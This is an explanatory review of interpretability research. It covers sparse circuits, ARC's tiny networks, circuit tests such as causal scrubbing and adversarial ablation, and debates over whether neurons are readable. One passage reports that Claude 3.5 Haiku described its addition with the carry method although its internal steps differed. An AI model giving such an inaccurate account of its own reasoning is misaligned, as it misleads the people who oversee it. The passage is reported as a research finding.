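Whether a weight seems interpretable also depends on what kind of rule a researcher allows. Inside an open string, one weight in the string circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark too early. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim allowed only rules about the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When they allowed rules that also use the previous eight tokens, the best score rose to 0.83.

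### What three simple cases can establish

Gao and colleagues' three case studies show that some circuits in weight-sparse models are understandable, at least on the task's own examples. The studies can't show how many are, because the researchers chose circuits that already looked simple. Even for these circuits, they give one nearly complete account, one simplified account and one partial account.

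Because the three circuits were chosen for looking simple, they cannot show whether small circuits are easier to understand than large ones. To test that, researchers would need to try to interpret circuits of many sizes and record how often they succeed. The sixteen-fold difference in size is an average over all 20 tasks, but nobody has reported interpreting the other 17 circuits by hand, or any of the dense model's circuits. It is therefore unknown how much easier a sixteen-fold reduction makes interpretation.

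The tasks were also simple. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, commented on Gao and colleagues' forum post that the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues write that their circuits for more complex tasks contain concepts spread over several nodes, which also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even if the method works well, and suggest that people may need automated tools to understand them.

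A random sample avoids favoring easy cases. Gao and colleagues show text that activates some randomly chosen nodes and describe the nodes as "somewhat interpretable", but they don't score them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim randomly sampled nonzero MLP weights from one of Gao and colleagues' models and used ten new sets of text to test rules for when each weight matters. About 15% of the weights had a rule that reliably passed. They consider this a lower bound because their rules are short programs that use only nearby tokens and can't easily express an idea such as "inside an unfinished list". But the rules don't describe what a weight computes, so establishing that would still take the kind of work Gao and colleagues did by hand, even for the 15% that passed.

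## Where size and understanding come apart

Gao and colleagues used a search to cut each circuit they explained out of a larger network, so a sceptic can always ask whether the intact network works the same way. This doubt doesn't arise when the circuit is the whole network. Some trained networks have so few weights that they all fit on one page, and researchers still can't fully explain them.

### Networks small enough to print

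In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to the field. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters. The next largest network on which it has spent substantial effort has 432 parameters, and ARC has not managed to understand it to the same degree.

The networks that ARC has studied longest receive a list of numbers and must give the position of the second-largest. They read one number at a time and update their hidden neurons at each step. If h holds the neurons' values and x is the next number, then

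h(new) = max(0, H × h(old) + I × x)

The weights in I multiply the new number, and those in H multiply the neurons' previous values. All neurons start at 0, and a neuron outputs 0 if its total is negative. After the last number, a third set of weights turns the neurons' values into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. With d neurons and n numbers, the model has d + d² + nd parameters.

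| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of a version ARC built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | all but 1 in 13,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons |

With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC's hand-built version of the smallest network has two neurons, here called p and q:

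- p(new) = max(0, −p + q + x)
- q(new) = max(0, p − q − x)
- score for the first position = p − q
- score for the second position = q − p

Suppose the list is 3, 1. After the first number, p is 3 and q is 0. After the second, p is max(0, −3 + 0 + 1) = 0 and q is max(0, 3 − 0 − 1) = 2. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly chooses the second position.

This works for any two numbers. After the first step, p − q equals the first number, because p stores the number if it is positive and q stores its absolute value if it is negative. After the second step, p − q equals the second number minus the first. The network therefore computes this difference and uses its sign, which is a complete algorithm that a human can understand.

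The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. ARC showed that the second position's lead over the first always has the form

a × (first number) − b × (second number)

where a and b are positive but depend on which neurons are active. There are six cases. In four of them, a and b differ in a way that cannot change the answer. In the other two, the network is accurate only if a and b are almost equal, and they match to within about 1 part in 2,048. From that small mismatch, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

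### Counting surprises

ARC defines an explanation as an estimate of a network's performance deduced from the network's structure rather than measured on examples. To judge whether an explanation amounts to full understanding, ARC uses surprise accounting. The total surprise is the surprise of the coincidences the explanation relies on plus whatever surprise remains about the network's accuracy once the explanation is known.

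ARC measures both in bits. A yes-or-no fact that could equally well have gone either way is worth 1 bit. A coincidence with a 1 in 2,048 chance is worth 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. For the 10-parameter network, the calculation is as follows:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the 10 parameters is positive or negative | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights in H is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
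| Which of a and b is larger in 4 of the cases | 4 |
| That a and b match to within 1 part in 2,048 in the other 2 cases | 22 |
| What remains surprising afterwards | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Training had to find weights that make a and b match, so ARC considers 40 bits a plausible figure for the optimisation too, and is fairly comfortable claiming full understanding. However, ARC did not measure how much optimisation the training involved, so that figure is a judgement.

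This standard penalises explanations that only list cases. ARC describes its analysis of the smallest network as "pretty 'brute force'", because ARC checked nearly every case separately. That is acceptable for six cases, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a much deeper network, the surprises in such a list would add up to far more bits than the weights contain, so the list could be correct in every detail and still not count as understanding.

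The 32-parameter network is already too deep to analyze by brute force alone. ARC shortened the analysis by using approximate symmetries between parts of the network, and is less certain that the result is a full understanding.

### Sixteen neurons, five of them explained

The 432-parameter network has only 16 hidden neurons. ARC looked for groups of neurons that receive almost nothing from the rest of the network, and worked out what five of them compute:

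- Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, leaving out the latest one.
- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that previous record, or 0 if it does not.
- Neuron 7 holds the amount by which the latest number falls short of the largest so far.
- Neuron 6 makes the same comparison as neuron 7 but ignores the number just before the latest.
- Neuron 1 makes it while ignoring the number two places before the latest.

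The trained weights match these descriptions only approximately. With idealised weights, the neurons take these values as the network reads 2, 5, 3, 4:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, neuron 7 is 1, so 4 is not the largest number. Neuron 1 excludes the 5 and is 0, so nothing else in the list is larger than 4. Together, these values show that 4 is the second-largest number so far.

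ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that compares the latest number with the largest of the others, leaving out each position in turn. This network is 99% accurate, but it does not explain the trained network. It needs 22 neurons, while the trained network has 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. Most of the remaining 11 trained neurons have many strong connections, so they can't be separated into small groups. ARC's descriptions are also approximate, and it has not worked out how the errors build up as one neuron feeds another, so it has no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy from the weights.

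Two readers attempted the challenge in the post's comments. One found that a simple formula closely predicts neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 from the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The reader acknowledged that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

The other reader found that almost every ablation badly damaged the network's accuracy, and that the network seems to encode the answer in two ways, depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest. ARC replied that the reader seemed to be getting close, and asked for an estimate of the network's accuracy. To give one, the reader would have to deduce the patterns from the weights instead of observing them in the activations.

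The reader then worked out which neurons are active at each step. With those known, the steps become matrix multiplications that can be combined into one. But the combined matrix differs for each ordered pair of positions the two largest numbers can occupy, and a list of ten numbers has 90 such pairs. The reader was unsure whether this was what ARC had asked for. The explanation may be correct, but it is closer to a list of cases than to a single procedure.

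A pruning search that froze individual neurons would probably keep nearly all 16. The resulting circuit would be small, sufficient and necessary. It would also be faithful, because it would be almost the entire model, but finding it would not show how it works.

ARC's standard is unusually strict, and ARC describes its own approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability". Someone could understand a network in an ordinary sense without being able to calculate its accuracy from the weights. But the published account of the 432-parameter network does not give a human-understandable algorithm either, because it does not explain what most of the neurons compute.

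This result gives some support to Gao and colleagues' approach, because the neurons ARC could explain were the ones with few strong connections. The network is dense, however, so the evidence about weight-sparse models is indirect.

### A chip with cells that should not have mattered

Engineers met a similar problem in hardware in the 1990s. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson used artificial evolution to configure a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 cells and no clock. A program tried random variations on the real chip and kept the better ones, whether or not an engineer could understand the design. After about 4,100 generations, the circuit seemed to work perfectly.

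Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed, much as researchers now prune neural networks. He first deleted every cell that had no path to the output, which removed about half of the cells and wires. Separately, he used a program that ablated cells with an arbitrary constant. It picked a cell at random, clamped its output to 0 or 1, and kept the clamp if performance did not fall. Some cells had individual effects too small for the program to detect. It clamped them one after another, and by the end their combined effect was obvious, so Thompson had to correct the result by hand.

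The remaining circuit had 32 cells. Some had no path to the output, so they looked unnecessary on the wiring diagram, yet clamping them made the circuit perform worse. Clamping one of them made the circuit fail badly, although that cell's own result was not sent anywhere. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Later analysis explained part of the circuit. The unexplained cells lie on or next to the path of signals whose timing is critical, and changing the delays in a simulation had a similar effect to disturbing those cells. Researchers also learned how two of the circuit's three main parts turn a brief oscillation in the third into a steady output.

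The researchers did not find out how the circuit measures time. While the input is high, the whole circuit settles into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds and stays there. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output reflects how long the input had been high. They guessed that some tiny unintended capacitance was slowly charging or discharging, but neither their simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

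The researchers did not know how the timing worked, but their partial understanding was still useful. Because the circuit resets itself in every cycle of the input, they could conclude that it was very unlikely to start malfunctioning after a long period of normal operation.

The comparison with neural networks is limited because a network's weights and equations fully specify its computation, so its neurons cannot affect each other through stray electrical effects. But a circuit diagram can omit part of this computation. In a transformer, for example, normalisation lets one node change another's contribution even if no edge connects them.

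### Correct answers from many partial rules

A circuit can also reproduce a behaviour well without containing anything like the procedure a person would expect. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It focused on Llama3-8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, and found similar results in three other models.

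Their circuit consists of most of the MLPs and a few attention heads, which copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. When they replaced everything else with its average over arithmetic prompts, the circuit scored 0.96 for sufficiency. A prompt scores 1 only if the correct answer ranks first, so this does not mean the circuit got 96% of the prompts right. Within the middle and late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for a high score.

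Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each important neuron's activation for different pairs of numbers. Many followed simple patterns. One neuron was strongly active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to properties of a single input, such as whether it was even. The researchers call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

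An invented example shows how several rules can produce an exact answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose each rule adds 1 to the score of every number that fits it:

| Rule active for 226 − 68 | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result is between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

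Only 158 fits all three. Without any one of the rules, 158 would tie with another number.

A program classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator as following at least one type of rule. To test these labels, Nikankin and colleagues zero-ablated all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell more on prompts to which the rule applied than on other prompts, but the average fall was only 29 percentage points from 95%, as expected if several rules support each answer. When they instead ablated neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular prompt, accuracy fell much further. It fell far less when they ablated the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

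This is good evidence that the rules matter, but it explains less than the account of the bracket circuit, which Gao and colleagues used to predict what kind of list would fool the model. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the prompts it got wrong. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was somewhat lower on those prompts, but the researchers had to add up the actual activations to find that out. Knowing which rules apply is therefore not enough to predict a mistake.

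The labels also leave some of the computation unexplained. A neuron that responds when the result is between 150 and 180 must already receive something like a rough subtraction, and its label doesn't explain where that comes from. The researchers chose the types of rule themselves and counted a neuron as following one if the match exceeded 60%, so a labelled neuron may depart from its rule on many prompts. They acknowledge that human ideas of what a rule looks like may have biased the categories, and warn that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

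Anthropic reported a similar mixture about five months later. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, using 30 million features in place of its MLP neurons. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes the model adding numbers with learned rules and "lookup table" features instead of the standard school method. One such feature is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

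To add 36 and 59, Claude uses one set of steps to estimate that the answer is about 92 and another to work out that it must end in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model's own description therefore can't replace an analysis of its parts.

A model can also use different routes to the same answer outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" partly by first identifying Texas and partly by a shortcut that skips this step. They caution that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those explanations cover a small fraction of what the model does.

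The impression of disorder may come partly from looking at one neuron or feature at a time. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* gives a tidier account, in which a model represents numbers as positions on several circles, adds them on each circle separately and in parallel, and combines the results. On a circle of period 5, for instance, 6 and 8 become 1 and 3, which add up to 4. On a circle of period 10, they add up to 14, which wraps around to 4.

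If that account is right, a neuron labelled "the result ends in 8" might be reading one position on the circle of period 10, and many apparently unrelated rules would be parts of one method. But 4 and 14 have the same positions on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so the model also needs longer periods or a separate estimate of size to tell them apart. Nikankin and colleagues discuss earlier work that found a similar periodic structure in how models add, and they regard that structure as only part of the mechanism. Counting neurons would not show which description is right, because the count is the same under both.

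### A large circuit with a short description

Conversely, a mechanism can be easy to describe but involve a great many parts. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, by Andrew and William Gao of Stanford University, examines how a model learns a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. The prompt might label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", then end with an unlabelled one for the model to label. The model can't have memorised what the labels mean, because they are arbitrary.

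The two researchers worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a dense model with 36 layers of 32 attention heads, or 1,152 heads in all. They describe a lookup in a table that the model builds as it reads:

1. About 20 "writer" heads copy the type of each example sentence to the position of its label. That position now holds both the type, which serves as a key, and the label itself.
2. At the end of the prompt, two heads identify the type of the new sentence.
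3. About 90 "reader" heads attend to labels whose sentences were of the same type and copy those labels to the end.
4. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label. Without them, the model tends to repeat whichever label came last.

The circuit also has a switch, or "gate", in which sixteen early heads detect whether any label has appeared more than once. If none has, the readers mostly attend to the start of the prompt and copy no particular label.

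The quotation-mark circuit also uses a key to find a token and then copies a value from it. A single attention head does this in OpenAI's weight-sparse model, while about 90 heads share the work in Qwen3-4B. Those heads do much the same job, so an explanation doesn't need to describe each one separately.

The researchers enlarged the circuit as they tested it. They began with 67 named heads, then added 12 that they found by ablating heads one at a time. When they kept only these 79 heads active at the end of the prompt and replaced every other head's output there with its output from a matched prompt, the margin for the correct label fell from 1.14 to 0.67 nats on one set of prompts. They later added 110 heads that mattered when the labels were ordinary words, bringing the total to 189, about 16% of the model's heads.

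The 189-head circuit raised the margin on the same prompts to 2.40 nats, more than twice the full model's. The researchers explain that many of the omitted heads reduce the margin, and they treat the result as evidence that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. But a circuit with a much larger margin does not match the full model, and the omitted heads that reduce the margin are part of how the full model computes its answer.

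The test also depended heavily on what replaced the other heads. When the researchers used averages over ordinary text, the 67 named heads did no better than 67 random heads or no heads. The researchers attribute this to pushing the model into a state that had never reached its later layers. The model is dense, so the result may not hold for Gao and colleagues' sparse models, but it is a reason to be cautious about using averages over ordinary text.

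The circuit is also far from minimal in the usual sense. Removing any single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats, while removing 20 of them together lowered it by 0.74. The researchers give a partial explanation. No head directly changes the margin by more than about 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least

1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5

and therefore seven heads. If output strength were the only reason for having so many readers, a few amplified ones could replace the rest. The researchers tested this by removing 17 of 20 readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the outputs of the other three by four recovered only about half of the loss, and multiplying by eight made things worse. The missing readers must therefore carry some information that the other three lack, and calling them all "readers" leaves out those differences.

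The description makes some successful predictions. The researchers used prompts with 12 examples to fit a formula for how much each reader head attends to matching labels. The formula also worked fairly well on prompts with one example of each type, with a median error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on prompts with 18 examples, the median error rose to 0.15, and the formula overestimated the attention of more than 90% of heads. The description also covers only a narrow task, choosing between labels for short sentences.

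To check that the description was specific enough to work as a procedure, the researchers set the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand to follow it. The hand-built model labelled new sentences correctly, and its gate responded to interventions the same way as the gate in Qwen3-4B.

They also trained a small transformer, with four layers of eight heads each, on a simplified version of the task. It learned to store types and labels at the same positions and look them up in the same way, but with only one or two readers instead of about 90.

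## Stricter tests and other measures of understanding

A circuit's size doesn't depend on what anyone thinks its nodes mean. If someone swapped the labels "quote detector" and "quote type classifier" in OpenAI's diagram, the circuit would still have 12 nodes and 9 edges. Researchers have proposed several measures that do depend on the explanation, or tests that are at least harder to pass than mean ablation.

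### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research (2022) designed causal scrubbing to test an entire explanation at once. The explanation must specify which parts of the network matter for a behaviour and what information each of them carries. If a node is supposed to carry only the quote type, swapping its activations between any two double-quoted strings should not affect the behaviour. The same should be true when a supposedly irrelevant node's activation is replaced with its activation on any other text.

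The test applies both rules throughout the network:

1. Pick a test string and start at the output.
2. For each node that feeds the output, draw another text at random. If the explanation says the node carries the quote type, the other text must have the same type of quotation mark. If it says the node is irrelevant, any text will do.
3. Do the same for the nodes that feed those nodes, and continue back to the input.
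4. Average the loss over many such runs and compare it with the intact model's loss.

If the explanation is right, the loss should barely change, even though the activations now come from many different texts.

An invented model shows how each rule can expose a mistake. For a double mark, node T is 3 in short strings and 1 in long ones. For a single mark, it is −3 in short strings and −1 in long ones. Node D is 2 in short strings and 0 in long ones. The margin in favour of the double mark is T − D, which always gives the right answer in the intact model. The mistaken explanation is that T carries only the quote type and D is irrelevant.

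| Test string | Change | T | D | Margin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, double | None | 3 | 2 | 1 | Correct |
| Long, double | None | 1 | 0 | 1 | Correct |
| Short, double | T comes from a long double-quoted string | 1 | 2 | −1 | Wrong |
| Long, double | D comes from a short string | 1 | 2 | −1 | Wrong |

The third row shows that T also carries information about length, and the fourth shows that D affects the answer. Activation patching with a matched pair would have missed both problems. Copying T from `print("hello` into `print('hello` leaves the length unchanged, so the model switches to the double mark, as the label "quote type" predicts.

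Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, so the evidence for these circuits comes from less demanding tests. This result doesn't refute their account of the quotation-mark circuit, because a failure can come from a wrong label, a missing node or the noise from swapping so many activations.

Causal scrubbing also has a loophole, because a more detailed label permits fewer swaps. Relabelling T "quote type and string length" would rule out the swap that failed. A researcher could even label every node "everything about this exact text", which rules out all swaps and can never fail. The test also can't distinguish between two labels that group texts in the same way. "The string opened with a double mark" and "the string should close with a double mark" permit the same swaps on correctly written code, so they get the same score.

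### Reducing activations to two values

Labelling a node "double or single" implies that its exact activation doesn't matter, only which side of a cut-off it falls on. Binarisation tests this by replacing each activation with one of two values. If only the side matters, the model should perform about as well as before.

Gao and colleagues found that sparser models look more interpretable when measured by circuit size, because their circuits are smaller, but less interpretable when measured by binarisation.

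One possible reason is that a model with fewer connections puts more information into the size of each activation. For example, a model that tracks nesting depth from 0 to 3 could use one node with four levels, or three yes-or-no nodes that mean "at least 1", "at least 2" and "at least 3". Neither version is obviously harder to understand, but the single node makes a smaller circuit and, unlike the three nodes, loses information when binarised.

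Binarisation is a poor general measure of interpretability because it penalises a node that clearly records a quantity. It is still a useful check on circuit size, since a node with four meaningful levels adds no more to the node count than a node with two.

### Ablating parts in random and harmful combinations

Mean ablation and zero ablation remove everything outside a circuit in one fixed way, so a circuit can pass because the errors from its missing parts happen to cancel. In the earlier example with the margin K + U − V, the circuit containing only K passed because U and V were always equal on the task's sentences.

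Randomised ablation removes a different selection of the supposedly unnecessary parts each time. With U and V, it is equally likely to remove both, neither, only U or only V. The loss is 0.13 when it removes both or neither and 1.52 when it removes only one, an average of about 0.83. The circuit of K alone therefore clearly misses the target of 0.15.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) built this idea into the training of their method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which splits a model's weights into subcomponents. For each input, a small additional network gives every subcomponent i an importance g(i) between 0 and 1. The program then multiplies the subcomponent by

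g(i) + (1 − g(i)) × r(i)

where r(i) is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, and one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between off and fully on. Training rewards low importances but also requires the model's output to stay the same for the random numbers drawn. A subcomponent can therefore be marked as unimportant only if removing any fraction of it does little harm.

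Random draws can miss a rare but damaging combination. If the damage requires 20 particular parts to be off and another 20 to be on, random on-off choices will produce that combination about once in a trillion attempts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a later paper by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, therefore used an adversary, a search for the combination that does the most damage. The six-part circuit for "The princess lost" failed this test.

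If the adversary has too much freedom, the test will reject good explanations as well. Suppose a model favours the right answer by a margin of 3, and 10,000 parts outside the circuit each shift that margin by 0.01, up or down at random on each text. Restoring a random half of them typically shifts the margin by about 0.7, which is rarely enough to change the answer. But an adversary that can choose a new combination for each text will restore the roughly 5,000 parts that lower the margin, reducing it by about 50. No circuit could pass unless it included nearly every part, even though none of these 10,000 parts does anything useful for the task.

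The same power let Drori's pruning search find a circuit for a task his model had never learned, but here the search is used to break an explanation. One way to limit the adversary is to make it use the same combination on many texts. On a new text, the small effects of the parts it restores would then mostly cancel, typically shifting the margin by 1 or less. The restricted adversary would still detect U and V, because restoring only U gives wrong answers on about half of the sentences. The result of an adversarial test therefore depends on how much freedom the adversary has, just as circuit size depends on the target loss.

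### Describing one weight at a time

All the tests so far begin with a task, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's July 2026 study tests rules for single weights that have to hold on any kind of text. It also covers two dense models, a comparison that Gao and colleagues' hand-interpreted circuits lack. The table gives the share of weights whose best rule, out of 100 candidates, passed on the text it was written from and on new text.

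| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most trustworthy because it excludes weights that passed by luck. In the sparse models, about 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights remained after correcting for the choice of text. In Pythia-70m, only 47% remained, so more than half of the variation in its scores came from the choice of text.

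The published summaries give different figures. The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% as the share of weights in sparse models that have a single short description, a range that matches none of the columns above. The workshop abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which are the rates for one new sample. Sparse models have higher rates than dense ones in every version, but the ratio varies widely. For Drori's two models, which have the same architecture, it is about 2 on one new sample and 6 on ten.

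The rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. Switching to another language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The measure therefore partly reflects how well the language model writes rules.

Some of the descriptions include details that a neuron's label would leave out. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers. Some of its nine input weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two-digit or three-digit ones. A neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its weights raise its activation on those words, while others tell them apart from similar words by lowering it on "thought" and "believed". Several also respond to commas and full stops.

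### Do most neurons already have one job?

Researchers train weight-sparse models because they expect ordinary networks to be hard to read. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability research startup Goodfire, disputes that expectation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026. He calls his argument a working hypothesis.

Cammarata helped establish the view he now rejects. He co-wrote the 2020 work that introduced the best-known example of a neuron with unrelated jobs, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. He now estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A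 pole is one end of a neuron's range, since large positive and large negative activations can mean different things.

He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that both images contain. He argues that most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed by generalising. One language neuron, for example, first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions of the model, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one type of car. The superposition hypothesis would predict that neurons in smaller models mix more unrelated concepts because there is less space.

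Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the 90% figure, because it changes with how many weak activations a researcher includes and with what counts as "one thing". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. If "iy" and "do it yourself" can count as one thing, a determined observer could find something in common in many other mixtures of meanings too.

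The improvement since 2023 is also smaller than the rise from 1.7% to 90% suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his Substack, thezvi, that the two figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. That is still a large change, but the tools and the standard for counting a neuron as interpretable have also changed.

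A looser definition matters less if the resulting descriptions make correct predictions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tests this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, a second language model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison because random text seldom mentions the neuron's topic. For example, one neuron responds mostly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes, and a description that mentioned only Colorado could still do well on such a test.

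In a harder test, the second model estimated the neuron's activation at every token. Tigges and colleagues replaced the strong activations with these estimates, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which supports their focus on strong activations. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

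In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, and an automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is good evidence against arbitrary mixing, but a neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

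### From readable parts to an algorithm

Labeling every neuron correctly is not enough to identify the algorithm. Suppose a network adds the activations of two neurons, correctly labeled "the first input is 1" and "the second input is 1". It computes OR if it answers yes when the sum is above 0.5, and AND if the threshold is 1.5 instead. Both versions have the same correct neuron labels, but they give different answers when exactly one input is 1.

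This problem arose with the permutation networks, where two teams had described the neurons correctly without explaining how they worked together. Nanda has a similar concern about large models. Hindustan Times reports that he thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does. A neuron that detects pointed objects and one that represents socks could together be part of a harmful plan that neither label would reveal.

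This is harder because many neurons work together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. Tigges and colleagues examine some of the connections by tracing which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output. This shows a neuron's role in several local circuits, but a complete account would also have to explain how those circuits combine to produce an answer.

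Other critics think the field is much further from understanding than the 90% figure suggests. A news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right because they measure different things, just as someone might recognise most of the words in a foreign book and still be unable to follow its argument.

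Cammarata replies to part of this concern in his essay by arguing that understanding builds on itself. Each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, he argues, so mapping a whole network may be easier than isolating one behaviour. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what researchers need. A direct test would be to use the labels and connections to predict an unexpected mistake, as Gao and colleagues did with long nested lists.

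### How short a proof can be

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that includes how the parts combine. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they used explanations of small transformers to prove that the models reach at least a certain accuracy. They judged each proof by its length (the computation needed to check it) and by how close the guaranteed accuracy was to the model's actual accuracy.

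Their transformers had to output the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are

64⁴ = 16,777,216

possible lists. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding. But suppose a researcher believes that the model attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The researcher could then check how strongly each number attracts attention compared with each smaller one, which involves at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, and calculate the worst that the smaller numbers could do to the output. A successful proof of this kind is much shorter because it relies on a pattern that holds across millions of lists.

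Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained with 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that were more faithful to the model gave tighter guarantees. Unlike a sufficiency score, a guarantee covers the intact model on every input in the task, so a circuit that works only because of ablation would not help to prove one.

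The main obstacle is that small errors add up. A real network follows any tidy explanation only approximately, and the leftover parts of its weights look like noise. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 and an explanation has three steps, each of which could be wrong by up to 1.2. In practice the errors may mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for a total error of 3.6, so it can't guarantee that the right answer stays ahead. The problem is similar to that of an unrestricted adversary, because a proof must also consider the worst combination of errors, however unlikely. ARC's surprise accounting avoids this problem by accepting an estimate instead of a guarantee.

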